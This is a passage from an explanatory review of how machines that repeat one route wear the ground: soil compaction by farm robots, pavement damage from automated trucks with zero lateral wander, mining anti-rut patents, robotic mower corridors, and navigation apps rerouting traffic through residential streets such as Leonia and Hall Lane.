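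Air permeability, which measures how easily air flows through the soil, declined later. Calleja-Huerta and colleagues found that it fell mainly between the sixth and tenth passes, after the pore volume had stopped changing, probably because the later passes blocked the large pores that conduct air without reducing the total pore space much further. By the tenth pass, air permeability was a fifth of its value after the first.

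The first pass also reduced the soil's cohesion, and Calleja Huerta and colleagues concluded that this made the soil more sensitive to later passes. A test that stopped after one pass would have missed both this effect and most of the loss of permeability.

None of the measurements exceeded the limits that agronomists consider critical for crops, so a rule that checked those limits after each pass would have allowed all ten. But Calleja-Huerta and colleagues concluded that the topsoil had begun to function less well, especially after six to ten passes, and recommended limiting the number of passes. In a companion study, the researchers buried sensors under the track and recorded vertical loads up to 32% greater than a standard model had predicted, according to Aarhus University. The model treats the robot's weight as constant, but a moving machine presses harder at some moments than at others.

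### Adding up the wheels

Farm vehicles have wheels that carry different weights, so counting passes is not enough to estimate the damage. Peters, Germer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing soil compaction risk*, used 20 field trials to find out how to combine the effects of different wheels. Tractors, slurry tanks and harvesters drove over a silty field in Germany, with one to eight wheels passing over the same spot and each wheel carrying roughly 1 to 11 tonnes. Water-filled tubes in the ground recorded how far the soil sank at three depths.

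Peters and colleagues sorted the wheels from heaviest to lightest and calculated an effective load:

$$L_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{L_i}{i^{\,n}}$$

Here $L_i$ is the load on the $i$-th heaviest of $k$ wheels, and the larger $n$ is, the less the lighter wheels count. Suppose four wheels carry 5 tonnes each. If $n$ is 0, every wheel counts in full and the effective load is 20 tonnes. If $n$ is 1, the effective load is 10.4 tonnes. If $n$ is very large, only one wheel counts and the effective load is 5 tonnes.

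The simple sum gave the best predictions, explaining 59% of the variation in how far the soil sank, compared with 43% for the heaviest wheel alone. For this soil and up to eight wheels, damage was therefore roughly proportional to the total load, and considering only the heaviest wheel would have missed much of the effect. Peters and colleagues warn that the rule cannot hold for an unlimited number of passes.

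Damage rises differently on other soils. In one study reviewed by Peters and colleagues, 16 passes of a fairly light wheel made the soil steadily denser, with no sign of leveling off. Several others in the review found that compaction rises with the logarithm of the number of passes, so going from one pass to two has the same effect as going from eight to sixteen. On freshly plowed, wet sandy loam, each of four passes added more resistance than the one before. On greenhouse soil, each pass of a very light robot had less effect than the one before.

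Peters and colleagues explain that soil compacts when the pressure on it exceeds a limit that depends on its texture, density and moisture. A light robot that takes the same route every day may stay below this limit on firm, dry ground and do almost no damage, but it could begin to leave ruts after rain. In *Changes in soil stress during repeated wheeling*, ruts under a tractor deepened linearly with the number of passes, and faster on wet soil, though the soil near the surface became denser when it was dry.

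Montagnon, Laconte and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Ground*, show a rut that a robot of about 700 kg made in freshly watered soil after only two passes. They argue that switching to lighter machines does not solve the problem, because the damage also depends on the soil's condition and how often a machine repeats its route. They also note that robots' software does not usually treat soil condition as a variable. Like the delivery robot, a robot programmed this way cannot distinguish its 200th crossing from its first.

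They propose having the robot measure its own effect on the ground. One lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, maps the ground in front of the robot, and a second maps the same ground after the wheels have passed. Software uses the difference between the two maps to estimate how far the wheels sank, how much soil they pushed aside instead of compressing, and how steep a slope the loose soil can hold. On a plot that the researchers had watered most heavily in the middle, the estimated sinkage rose and fell with the amount of water.

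Even equipment built for the purpose could detect the effect of a single pass only moderately well. Near the ruts, the surface height changed by an average of 9 mm, but the same comparison on untouched soil beside them gave an apparent change of 5 mm. Montagnon and colleagues did not measure how ruts deepen over many passes, and they left it to future work to make the robot change its route in response.

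Soil can also take longer to recover than most of the plants in Cole's experiments. Science Societies' *fast to compact slow to recover* describes an experiment in which compacted soil had not fully recovered after two years. Roots and earthworms had opened new channels for air and water, but total pore space had not increased. When soil recovers this slowly, damage from passes months apart can still add up.

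### When to spread traffic and when to concentrate it

If a fleet has to cross an area many times, should it use one lane or several? The answer follows from the damage curve, by a short calculation that is an inference from the experiments and not one of their results. Let $f(n)$ be the damage to one lane after $n$ passes, with $f(0)=0$. If the fleet makes $N$ passes and divides them equally among $K$ lanes, each lane receives $N/K$ passes and the total damage is

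$$D=K\,f\!\left(\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

With $x=N/K$ passes per lane, this is the same as $D=N\cdot f(x)/x$. Since $N$ is fixed, the best arrangement has the lowest average damage per pass, $f(x)/x$. If damage saturates, the average falls as more passes share a lane, so concentrating the traffic is better. If damage accelerates, the average rises, so spreading the traffic is better. If damage is proportional to the number of passes, the average is constant and the number of lanes makes no difference.

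For example, suppose a fleet makes 200 passes and can put them all on one lane or divide them among four. If 1 stands for the complete destruction of one lane, the totals are:

| Damage curve | Formula for $f(n)$ | One lane | Four lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $n/200$ | 1 | 1 |
| Saturating | $1-e^{-n/50}$ | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Accelerating | $(n/200)^2$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Threshold at 60 passes | 0 below 60, then 1 | 1 | 0 |
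| Threshold at 40 passes | 0 below 40, then 1 | 1 | 4 |

With saturating damage, 50 passes destroy 63% of a lane. Spreading 200 passes over four lanes therefore destroys the equivalent of 2.53 lanes, compared with 0.98 if all 200 are on one lane. With accelerating damage, a quarter of the traffic does a sixteenth of the damage to each lane, so using four lanes does a quarter as much total damage as using one.

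When damage occurs only at a threshold, spreading traffic across several lanes prevents all of it if every lane stays below the threshold, but otherwise ruins several lanes instead of one. If the threshold is 60 passes, dividing 200 passes between two lanes gives each 100 and ruins both. Three lanes receive about 67 each, and all three are ruined. Four lanes receive 50 each, and none is damaged. But if the fleet grows by a fifth, to 240 passes, each of the four lanes reaches 60 and all four are ruined.

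Cole's measurements favor keeping walkers on one lane through the ferns but spreading them out on the sedge, the two extreme types of vegetation. Suppose 600 people have to cross, either on one lane or on eight lanes with 75 people each. Among the ferns, 75 passes destroy 86% of the cover, so eight lanes would lose the equivalent of 6.9 whole lanes, about seven times the most that a single lane could lose. On the sedge, 600 passes on one lane destroy half its cover, but 75 passes on each of eight lanes cause no loss that Cole could detect.

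The choice can also depend on when the damage matters. Suppose vegetation loses most of its cover after 150 passes but recovers within a year from up to 200. Dividing 450 passes among three lanes would leave three damaged strips this summer but none next summer. Using a single lane would leave only one damaged strip, but it might still be bare next summer. A gardener preparing for a graduation ceremony could reasonably choose one lane, while a ranger planning for the next decade could choose three.

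Under continuous traffic, total wear also depends on how the ground recovers. In the active walker model, regrowth is proportional to wear, and steady-state wear levels off as traffic increases. Traffic that keeps one lane at 0.91 of its maximum wear would, if split evenly, keep each of four lanes at 0.71, for a total of 2.86, so concentrating it causes less total wear. If the ground instead repairs a fixed amount of wear each day, spreading traffic can prevent wear from accumulating. A lawn that can repair five crossings' worth of wear a day on each of four lanes can absorb 20 evenly spread crossings a day indefinitely, but the same traffic on a single lane would leave 15 crossings' worth of unrepaired wear each day.

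Adding up the damage across lanes also assumes that equal amounts are equally bad wherever they occur. One deep gully may be worse than ten faint tracks with the same total loss of plants, for example because the gully carries away soil that can't be replaced. But one clear path through a meadow may bother visitors less than ten faint ones.

### Marked trails, farm lanes and random routes

In popular places, park managers usually mark a trail and ask people to stay on it. On land with few visitors, they may ask people to spread out instead, so that no route becomes visible. Cole estimated that about 75 people could follow one route through the huckleberry and two other fragile vegetation types before a trail developed, and about 400 a year through the three most durable types.

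Because of these limits, the policy has to change with the number of visitors. If 150 people a year cross the huckleberry, splitting them among three routes would keep each route well below the limit. If 5,000 people cross it, they would need at least 67 evenly used routes, but visitors won't spread out that evenly. Once a few routes become visible, they attract more walkers, and spreading people out no longer works. A single trail then does less harm, as long as it doesn't erode.

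Farmers also tend to concentrate their traffic. According to Montagnon and colleagues, the dominant response to compaction is controlled traffic farming, in which all machines drive on the same permanent lanes. This fits the saturating curve on loose soil, where the first pass can cause up to four fifths of all the compaction that traffic will ever cause on a strip. It therefore makes sense to reuse compacted strips and leave the rest of the field alone.

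Some route-planning software applies the same principle. *Partial Field Coverage Based on Two Path Planning Patterns* (Plessen, 2017) plans routes for a light sprayer that must return to the field's edge several times to refill. The sprayer may turn only on its existing tracks, because new turns would crush more crop and compact more soil.

Permanent lanes can be worthwhile even if compaction is proportional to the number of passes. The total compaction is then the same wherever the machines drive, but a farmer mainly cares about the crop, and once nothing grows in a lane, further passes deepen the ruts without reducing the harvest. The main drawback is water erosion. Calleja Huerta and colleagues warn that compacted wheel tracks can become erosion hotspots, in which case the damage may spread beyond the lane.

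Making robots choose at random among equally short routes can increase the total damage, because it spreads out traffic that a deterministic policy would keep on one route. It does not lower the fleet's expected reward. With the saturating curve in the table, 200 robots choosing at random among four routes would do about two and a half times as much damage as 200 robots all taking the same one. Road engineers face a similar choice with trucks on asphalt, which has its own damage curve.

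Even where spreading passes across lanes is right, choosing lanes at random is an imperfect way to do it. Suppose again that a lane is ruined at 60 passes and the fleet makes 200. If the robots take the four lanes in turn, each lane receives 50 passes and survives. If each robot picks a lane at random, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one lane reaches 60. Taking turns avoids this risk, but it requires a shared count of the fleet's crossings, and a robot that considers only its own trip does not have one.

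## Pavement studies of trucks that all take the same line

Every truck that passes over an asphalt road bends it slightly. After millions of passes, fatigue cracks form at the bottom of the asphalt, where the bending stretches it most, and spread up to the surface. The wheels also press ruts into the road. Several research groups have modeled how much faster both kinds of damage would develop if automated trucks held the same line more precisely than human drivers can.

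### How human drivers spread the wear

Lateral wander is the sideways spread of vehicle positions within a lane. *A Literature Review on Wheel Wander* (Gungor, 2018) attributes it to drivers' habits, the wind and the mechanical alignment of vehicles. Truck positions roughly follow a bell curve, and the main American design guide assumes a standard deviation of 10 inches (25 cm), which would put about two thirds of trucks within 25 cm of the average line and 95% within 50 cm. Engineers allow for this spread when they predict how long a road will last, so the predicted life depends partly on trucks not all taking the same line.

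Lane-keeping software removes most of the spread in trucks' side-to-side positions. It uses the lane markings to measure how far the vehicle is from the center and steers it back. If designers reward the software only for staying close to the center, the optimal policy is to stay exactly there, and every truck running that policy puts its wheels on the same two strips of road. Pavement researchers call this zero wander, as opposed to uniform wander, in which trucks use every position in the available width equally often.

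A single pass by an automated truck does no more damage than a pass by a human-driven truck with the same weight, tires and speed. The difference in cumulative damage comes entirely from where the other trucks drive.

### Total damage and peak damage

Engineers usually add up fatigue with Miner's rule. If a road can bear a million passes of a certain load, each pass uses up a millionth of its life. For traffic with several kinds of load, the total damage is

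$$D=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

$n_i$ is the number of passes with load $i$, and $N_i$ is the number of such passes that would make the road fail. The road fails when $D$ reaches 1. For example, if a road can bear one million heavy axles or ten million light ones, then half a million heavy axles and five million light ones will together make it fail.

The rule applies separately to each point across the lane. Let $g(u)$ be the share of life that one pass uses up at a distance $u$ to the side of the wheels. If $N$ identical trucks pass with their wheels at positions $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the damage at point $y$ is

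$$D(y)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(y-x_j)$$

Adding this up over the width of the road gives

$$\int D(y)\,dy=N\int g(u)\,du$$

If the pavement is the same everywhere, the summed damage does not depend on the positions $x_j$, so spreading the trucks out leaves it unchanged. The same is true of any damage that is proportional to the number of passes. But the positions do affect the highest value of $D(y)$, which matters because a road needs repair when its worst strip fails.

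As an illustration, divide the path of a wheel into five strips, each of which can bear a million passes. After a million trucks, the damage is:

| Wander | Damage to the five strips | Sum | Trucks until the first strip fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 million |
| Bell-shaped | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 2.5 million |
| Uniform | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 5 million |

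If every truck takes the same line, the road fails when one of its five strips wears out, while the other four are unworn. Spreading the trucks evenly across the strips makes the road last five times as long, but all five strips wear out together, so the eventual repair covers more of the road.

### The Hasselt simulations

*Automated Trucks' Impact on Pavement Fatigue Damage* (2024), a study from Hasselt University in Belgium, applies Miner's rule to 864 scenarios. The researchers started with a finite-element model, which divides a simulated road into small blocks and calculates how each one deforms. They placed a load of 40 kN (about four tonnes) on a pair of tires and calculated how much the bottom of the asphalt stretched directly below the load and at 89 points on either side, three centimeters apart.

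An equation from the American design guide then converted the stretching at each point into damage. The number of passes a road can bear falls with roughly the fourth power of the strain (the stretching relative to the original length), so a point that stretches half as much takes about 6% as much damage. Most of the damage occurs close to the tires, so moving a truck sideways by a few tens of centimeters can prevent almost all the damage to the strip it would otherwise have driven on.

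The researchers shifted this damage profile to match each truck's position and added up the damage from 30 million axle loads, the traffic they assumed for 20 years. They repeated this for 36 pavements of different thicknesses and stiffnesses, testing each with two lane widths, zero and uniform wander, and six shares of automated trucks from 0% to 100%.

On their reference pavement, which has 10 cm of asphalt, the peak damage was as follows when all the trucks were of one kind:

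| Trucks | 3.5 m lane | 3 m lane |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | 6.70 | 7.61 |
| Automated, zero wander | 25.38 | 25.38 |
| Automated, uniform wander | 6.23 | 12.02 |

In the wider lane, traffic made up only of automated trucks caused 7.05% less peak damage than human drivers when the trucks had uniform wander, and 278.57% more when they had zero wander. These were the extremes of the range across both lanes. When trucks with zero wander made up just 20% of the traffic in the wider lane, the peak rose to 9.94, or 48% above its level with human drivers alone.

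Taken literally, a damage of 6.70 means that the reference pavement would fail after 4.5 million loads from human-driven trucks, long before the planned 30 million. With zero wander, it would fail after 1.2 million. The reference pavement is therefore much too weak for the modeled traffic, and the 279% figure may not apply to stronger roads. With twice as much asphalt, peak damage fell by 43% under zero wander but by only 6% under uniform wander. Zero wander then did about two and a half times as much damage as uniform wander, instead of four times, probably because thicker asphalt spreads each load sideways, which partly replaces the effect of wander.

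Stronger roads could also compensate for precise steering. Doubling the stiffness of the layer under the asphalt cut the peak by about three quarters under both kinds of wander. A fleet with zero wander would then do slightly less damage than human drivers do to the original pavement, but strengthening the road would cost money.

The Hasselt researchers advise relying on the trends in their results, not the exact percentages. Miner's rule assumes that damage adds up linearly and ignores how cracks grow, and the simulations leave out cracks that start at the surface. In an earlier model by Chen and colleagues, which the Hasselt paper cites, zero wander caused 2.7 times as much fatigue damage as human driving, compared with 3.8 times in the Hasselt model.

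### Why narrow lanes leave little room to wander

Because automated trucks steer precisely, road agencies could save money by building narrower lanes for them, but narrower lanes leave less room for the trucks to vary their paths. The simulated trucks are 2.59 m wide. A 3.5 m lane leaves 0.91 m of free width, while a 3 m lane leaves only 0.41 m, so a truck in the narrower lane can move 20.5 cm to either side of the center before it touches a line. The pair of tires on each side of an axle is about 53 cm wide, so in the 3 m lane the wheel paths overlap even when one truck keeps as far left as possible and the next as far right as possible.

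Uniform wander over 0.41 m has a standard deviation of 12 cm, half the 24 cm that the Hasselt researchers assumed for human drivers in a 3 m lane. This explains why uniform wander does 58% more damage than human driving in that lane. In the wider lane, the two spreads are similar (26 cm and 29 cm), and uniform wander does slightly less damage because the trucks don't bunch up in the middle.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the automated trucks, which in the model never cross a lane line. If the positions of human-driven trucks follow a bell curve centered in the 3 m lane, with a standard deviation of 24 cm, about 39% of those trucks are over one of the lines. Some of the human drivers' advantage in the narrow lane therefore comes from using road outside it.

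Real automated trucks might have even less room. *Development of a Finite Element Model to Analyze the Lateral Drift* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) points out that wind, rain or snow can push a vehicle sideways, so driving right beside the lane marking endangers traffic in the next lane. The researchers reserve a safety margin that grows with speed and let the trucks wander only in the remaining space. In their simulations of an expressway near Nanjing with 3.75 m lanes, uniform wander still produced shallower ruts than the alternatives.

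### Smaller estimates from Texas

Researchers in Texas predicted a much smaller effect on fatigue. According to *Optimization of Lateral Wandering of Automated Vehicles*, a road's fatigue life would be 20% shorter with automated vehicles than with human drivers. Ruts would be 13% deeper and would reach a critical depth 30% earlier. The team later raised its estimates to a 22% shorter life and 30% deeper ruts.

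A 20% shorter life means that damage builds up 25% faster, compared with 279% faster in the worst Hasselt scenario. Much of this gap is probably because the Texas team assumed that the lateral position of automated vehicles has a standard deviation of 7.5 cm instead of zero, and simulated a road with 20 cm of asphalt instead of 10 cm.

The team based the 7.5 cm on measurements of only one automated vehicle. It drove several times along a straight, clearly marked mile of a former air base at 20 mph, recording its position three times a second. The standard deviation was between 3 and 7.5 cm, and the team used the highest value as a cautious estimate. They didn't test any trucks, curves or highway speeds. The 25 cm for human drivers came from the design guide.

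The pavement is affected by the spread of many vehicles at one point, which also differs from one vehicle's deviations along a mile of road. If every truck in a fleet runs the same software and drifts 5 cm to the left at the same bend, each truck deviates from the center but the fleet has no wander there. Trucks from different manufacturers might each hold a steady line a few centimeters apart, which would give the traffic more wander than any single truck has.

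*Optimization of Lateral Wandering of Automated Vehicles* also warns of hydroplaning, in which a film of water lifts a car's tires off the road. Because roads slope to the side to drain rain, a narrow rut holds deeper water than a wide one of the same depth. On a road with a slope of 1.5%, a rut 7.5 mm deep and 90 cm wide holds water up to 0.75 mm deep, but a rut 60 cm wide holds 3 mm. According to the paper's calculations, the deeper water would lower the speed at which hydroplaning starts from 64 to 48 mph. Human drivers who share the lane would face this risk too.

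### A Hungarian model with three wheel positions

A more recent model comes from Széchenyi István University in Győr, Hungary. *Finite Element Modeling of Different Autonomous Truck Combinations* (2026) compares four trucks weighing 36 to 50 tonnes, each with three types of tires. According to the abstract, uniform wander reduced rutting by 36% and fatigue damage by 28% on average.

These numbers have different meanings in the paper's conclusions. There, 36% is the reduction in rutting for only one of the four trucks when it changes from zero to uniform wander. The 28% is the reduction in fatigue damage for two of the trucks when they change from ordinary double tires to a new type of wide tire, so it may have nothing to do with wander. Elsewhere in the paper, the reduction in damage from uniform wander is 48%. The results support the claim that uniform wander helps, but not a precise estimate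 of how much.

The model also represents wander very coarsely, with only three truck positions at 30, 50 and 70 cm from the center of the lane. For uniform wander, it gives the three results equal weight. For human drivers, it weights them by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 cm, so the only difference is that the middle position counts for about 55% instead of 33%. The Hasselt researchers calculated damage at steps of three centimeters, which shows much more clearly where wheel paths overlap and where the damage peaks.

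### Physical tests with and without wander

Engineers can test the effect of wander with a heavy vehicle simulator, a machine that rolls loaded truck wheels over a short piece of real pavement thousands of times. Gungor describes a 2008 experiment by Wu and Harvey on two identical sections with 100 mm of asphalt. On one section, the wheels followed the same line every time. On the other, they moved 50 mm sideways after each pass until they had shifted 400 mm, then moved back gradually.

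After 3,000 passes, the deepest rut was about 25% shallower on the section with wander than on the one without. Wander also changed the rut's shape, moving the deepest point from directly under one of the two tires toward the space between them. The wander covered 0.4 m, almost the same as the 0.41 m available to a truck in a 3 m lane, so even that much room seems to reduce rutting.

*Traffic channelisation and pavement deterioration* (2022) cites experiments in South Africa and California in which ruts deepened 25% to 45% faster without wander. In a test in Virginia, a wheel confined to a band about 10 cm wide made ruts 57% deeper than one that wandered like human-driven traffic. The wheel moved at only 4 mph over asphalt heated to 40 °C, conditions that make ruts form quickly, so the exact percentage may not apply to a highway.

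The tests therefore fit the Texas team's later estimate of 30% deeper ruts better than its earlier estimate of 13%. But these results do not test the much larger predictions for fatigue cracks.

Evidence from ordinary traffic is weaker. In a study titled *Traffic channelisation and pavement deterioration*, researchers filmed 105 vehicles at each of 100 places along a road in Portsmouth, England, and compared the vehicles' side-to-side wander with the depth of the ruts. All the places had the same type of asphalt and similar traffic. According to the abstract, the difference between the traffic that wandered least and the traffic that wandered most was related to a seven-fold difference in rut depth.

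The ruts were shallow, so small differences could produce large ratios. A rut of 2.1 mm is seven times as deep as one of 0.3 mm, but both are too shallow to worry a driver. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical difference in wander between places was associated with a difference of only 0.26 mm in rut depth. Westbound lanes had ruts 1.6 mm deeper than eastbound lanes, which the model did not explain. The correlation between wander and rut depth was −0.22, so wander alone accounted for about 5% of the variation in depth.

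The Portsmouth data still show that roads with less wander tend to have deeper ruts, even when human drivers cause all the wear. The effect might grow as a road ages, because deep ruts can guide wheels into the same path, which deepens the ruts further. The ruts in Portsmouth were too shallow to test this. Where traffic is channelized, such as at bus stops, British engineers already follow a rule of thumb and design the road for twice the expected load. That rule comes from a theoretical calculation in 1983, and the Portsmouth researchers recommend replacing it with one based on how much vehicles wander.

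### Uniform wander as a remedy

Automated trucks could spread their wear more evenly than human drivers do. In the Texas simulations, uniform wander over about a meter made the road's fatigue life 16% longer than under human drivers. An agency that knew most trucks would wander this way could build a thinner road or repair it less often.

*Automated Trucks' Impact on Pavement Fatigue Damage* describes two ways to spread trucks across the lane. Each truck could vary its own position over time, or the trucks in a platoon (a group that drives close together under automatic control) could each hold a slightly different line. The second method requires the trucks to communicate.

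Independent trucks could achieve nearly the same result without communicating if each one picked a random offset at the start of its trip. If 30 million trucks choose at random among 30 offsets, each offset will receive about a million trucks, typically varying by only about 0.1%. Random choice was risky for the 200 robots on the lawn because a few extra crossings could ruin a lane, but over millions of passes the relative differences are tiny. The policy must include the random choice, because a deterministic policy based only on the lane markings would give every truck the same offset.

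Trucks in a platoon have a reason to line up exactly, because driving in each other's slipstream saves fuel, but even small sideways offsets can reduce damage to the road. Yeganeh, Vandoren and Pirdavani (2022), in *Pavement rutting performance analysis of automated vehicles*, describe simulations by Song and colleagues of two trucks driving one behind the other. Moving one truck 5 cm to the side reduced fatigue damage by 8.5%, and moving it 15 cm reduced it by 41%. With two equally heavy trucks, an offset can reduce peak damage by at most half, when their wheels damage completely separate strips, so 15 cm achieved most of the possible benefit.

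Uniform wander may not always be the best pattern. The traffic stops abruptly at both sides, whereas human-driven traffic thins out gradually. Yeganeh and colleagues report that this abrupt change accelerated damage at the edges of the loaded area in their earlier simulations.

The best pattern also depends on where other traffic drives. If human drivers already wear out the middle of the lane, automated trucks should use the sides more. Yeganeh and colleagues cite a simulation by Chen and colleagues in which automated trucks spread out over two separate bands. When the automated trucks made up more than half of the traffic, the road needed maintenance 2.3 years later. With zero wander, it needed maintenance up to 1.56 years earlier.

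### What nobody has measured on public roads

None of these studies measured a road that automated trucks had worn down. The simulators ran real wheels over real asphalt, along a path that engineers chose. The Texas team measured a real automated vehicle but calculated its effect on the road. *Evaluation Method for the Impacts of Truck Platoons Lateral Control* (2025) still describes faster damage from platoons as likely rather than observed. Fleets of automated trucks do drive on mine roads, but those roads are unpaved.

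The most important missing number is the wander of a whole fleet at one point on a highway. Automated trucks will wear a road much as human drivers do if it is 20 cm, but the zero-wander predictions will be nearly correct if it is 3 cm. Engineers could use the Portsmouth method to film where the trucks drive, then compare the results with routine surveys of rut depth. They would need to do this for several years and include a similar road with few automated trucks to separate the effect of steering from those of weather and age.

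## Deployed machines that repeat one route: mines, lawns and streets

Mining engineers began experimenting with driverless equipment in the mid-1990s, according to ASME's *Self-Driving Mining Trucks*. Mine trucks drive on dirt, which is easier to damage than asphalt, and by 2001 an inventor had applied for a patent on a way to keep the trucks from cutting ruts.

### Ruts in mine roads

*Anti-rut system for autonomous-vehicle guidance*, a US patent granted in 2002, attributes ruts in mine roads, which are usually temporary and unpaved, to precise steering. A human driver who sees a rut forming can steer around it, which keeps it from getting deeper. Engineers have worked hard to keep driverless trucks within centimeters of what the patent calls a predetermined optimal path, mainly for safety and efficiency, but greater accuracy makes the ruts worse.

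Mining companies value the same precision. In ASME's article, Michael Murphy, a chief engineer at Caterpillar, says that human drivers can veer slightly off course, while autonomous trucks "just do the job, over and over." A central computer picks routes to maximize productivity, so the trucks repeat the same paths.

The patent's remedy is to vary the truck's path within a corridor around the optimal one. A computer at the mine's base station generates alternative paths inside the corridor and guides the truck along a different one on each trip, which spreads the wear. The corridor can be wider after rain, when ruts form faster, and narrower when the ground is dry and hard. It may also have to be narrower where many vehicles are driving, for safety, so the busiest stretches, which most need the wear spread out, may have the least room for it.

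Letting each truck drift freely and correcting its steering only at the edge of the corridor would be simpler, but according to the patent, it can fail to spread the wear evenly. A cut in the road tends to pull wheels along it, so once the first groove forms, later trucks no longer take random lines, and the groove becomes a deep rut.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a corridor has room for ten lines, and every 100 meters a drifting truck has a 50% chance of moving to one of the other nine. In the long run, each line carries 10% of the traffic. Now suppose one line has a groove, and a truck in it has only a 5% chance of leaving per 100 meters. Trucks then spend ten times as long in the groove as on any other line, so it carries 10/19, or 53%, of the traffic. As the groove gets deeper, trucks leave it even less often, a feedback similar to the one that bundles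 footpaths together.

If the base station imposes a line, the truck steers out of the groove. The lines can be random, but in the patent's preferred version the trucks work through a chosen set of lines on a schedule. This requires a shared record of trips, which a mine can keep because its control system already tracks every truck.

The patent shows that developers of guidance systems expected the problem, but it contains no measurements of ruts and does not show that any mine adopted the method. The method added to the collision-avoidance system that Burns (2002) had patented in *Dynamic safety envelope for autonomous-vehicle collision avoidance system*. Later patents that cite the anti-rut method include one from IBM on "wear leveling" for roads, one from Intel on randomizing the motion of automated vehicles within a lane, and one on a robotic mower.

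Other engineers have programmed vehicles to do the opposite. *Laser-Based Rut Detection and Following System for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Ordonez, Chuy and colleagues, 2011) starts from the off-road driving rule of keeping the wheels in existing ruts when possible. That may be the best policy for one vehicle on one trip. But if a whole fleet followed it, all the other vehicles would steer into the first one's ruts, even if they had planned different paths.

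### Tracks left by robotic mowers

Some robotic mowers navigate using a boundary wire, which marks the edge of the lawn, and a guide wire, which leads back to the charging station. Driving exactly along the guide wire on every trip would be the simplest policy, but it could wear a track into the grass. Husqvarna's *How to adjust the corridor width in a boundary wire Automower® installation* explains that its mowers instead run at a variable distance from the wire. The company calls the strip of lawn they use a corridor, the same term used in the mining patent.

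According to Husqvarna, owners can set the corridor width from 1 to 9. The factory setting is 9 for the guide wire and 6 for the boundary wire. At 0, the mower drives over the middle of the guide wire. A Husqvarna manual on ManualsOnline lists one model's corridor as 50 cm wide.

In another manual, Husqvarna warns that a high setting for corridor width reduces the risk of tracks but can make it difficult for the mower to enter a passage. Passages can be as narrow as 60 cm, according to Husqvarna's *How to lay a guide wire in an Automower® installation*, and some mowers adjust the corridor automatically to fit. In a narrower corridor, the wheels have less room to spread their wear, as with trucks in a narrow highway lane.

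Robomow, another maker, varies the distance its RS and RC models keep from the wire. It tells owners of its RX models not to worry about tracks, because those mowers cut the grass once a day at most. This advice makes sense if the grass recovers between trips, as it would on the hypothetical lawn that can repair a few crossings' worth of wear a day.

The makers' pages show that companies build variation into the policy before they sell the machine, but they do not give the number of trips it takes to form a track or how well the corridor prevents one. Customers give these companies a good reason to add variation, since a mower's owner usually owns the lawn too, and a mining company uses the roads that its own trucks damage. On public streets, much of the harm falls on people who are not customers.

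### Navigation apps and residential streets

A navigation app can send many human drivers along routes chosen by a single policy. Jane Macfarlane, who directs a research center on smart cities in Berkeley, wrote in *Your Navigation App Is Making Traffic Unmanageable* (2019) that the apps typically minimize each driver's travel time and ignore whether residential streets can absorb the traffic. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) emphasizes that the apps cause traffic problems while working as designed.

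Navigation services tend to give similar routes to drivers who make similar requests. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* reports simulations of three Italian cities in which routes and carbon dioxide emissions became more concentrated as more drivers used these services. The researchers attribute this to the similar recommendations. Residential streets are harmed when the fastest route runs through them, but traffic can also concentrate on main roads, so this result alone does not show harm to residential streets.

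*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) points out that an app may send drivers off the major roads, sometimes to save only a negligible amount of time. The cumulative effect is noise, pollution and traffic jams for residents, and the extra traffic can wear out roads that local authorities then have to repair. But small savings also add up, and 600 drivers who each save two minutes save 20 hours in total. That may or may not justify the disturbance, which an app that counts only travel time doesn't take into account.

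The apps do respond to one effect of their own advice, congestion. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) models the I-210 freeway in Pasadena, California, and the main city roads on either side of it. In the model, more traffic moved onto the city roads as the share of drivers with apps grew, until all the routes took equally long at about 17% app use. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver could save time by switching routes. The city roads have stop signs and traffic lights, and they handle the diverted traffic less efficiently than a freeway would.

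Congestion therefore limits the diversion, but the limit may be far above what residents can tolerate. Suppose a jammed freeway takes 20 minutes, and a residential shortcut takes 12 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If the freeway stays that slow, the app will keep sending cars down the shortcut until there are 800 on it. Residents might find 300 unbearable, but with 300 cars the shortcut is still five minutes faster than the freeway.

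Some cities have used the apps' response to congestion to get rid of the traffic. Communications of the ACM's *You Can Get There From Here* reports that Berkeley put giant flowerpots in intersections to slow drivers down. The lower speeds then show up in the apps' data, and the street becomes a less attractive shortcut. In the example, obstacles that add three minutes to the trip would cut traffic from 800 cars to 500, but they would also slow down residents.

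The same article describes Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, where two small vehicles may not be able to pass each other. The lane carries 125 to 150 vehicles on a typical day. During a delay on the nearby interstate, apps sent 600 drivers down it, some in buses and trucks with 50-foot trailers. At least three heavy vehicles got stuck and needed towing. After studying the traffic for about a year, the town made Hall Lane one-way, which has helped end the problem there. The police chief said that neighboring small streets had not been affected yet.

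In both places, the local government changed the street rather than the app's policy. Macfarlane told *Communications of the ACM* that she knew of no changes to the routing software. *Traffic jam by GPS* suggests that apps could tell drivers when a route would disturb a neighborhood, for example when children are leaving school. Some drivers might then choose to spend a few more minutes on the highway.

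### The road closures in Leonia

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. Its police chief said that apps such as Waze regularly sent thousands of cars a day through the borough, which had 18 officers, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). In January 2018, Leonia closed 60 streets during rush hours to drivers who neither lived nor worked there, a plan Planetizen had reported in advance. Violators faced a $200 penalty or up to 15 days in jail.

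The closures calmed the traffic, according to *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018), but small businesses complained that they were losing customers. The borough's attorney later said that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance, News 12 New Jersey reported. But the apps were showing the streets as off-limits to outsiders, according to CBS News. The change to the apps' maps may therefore have accounted for much of the effect, because it altered the route for all their users at once. The new road signs probably deterred some drivers too.

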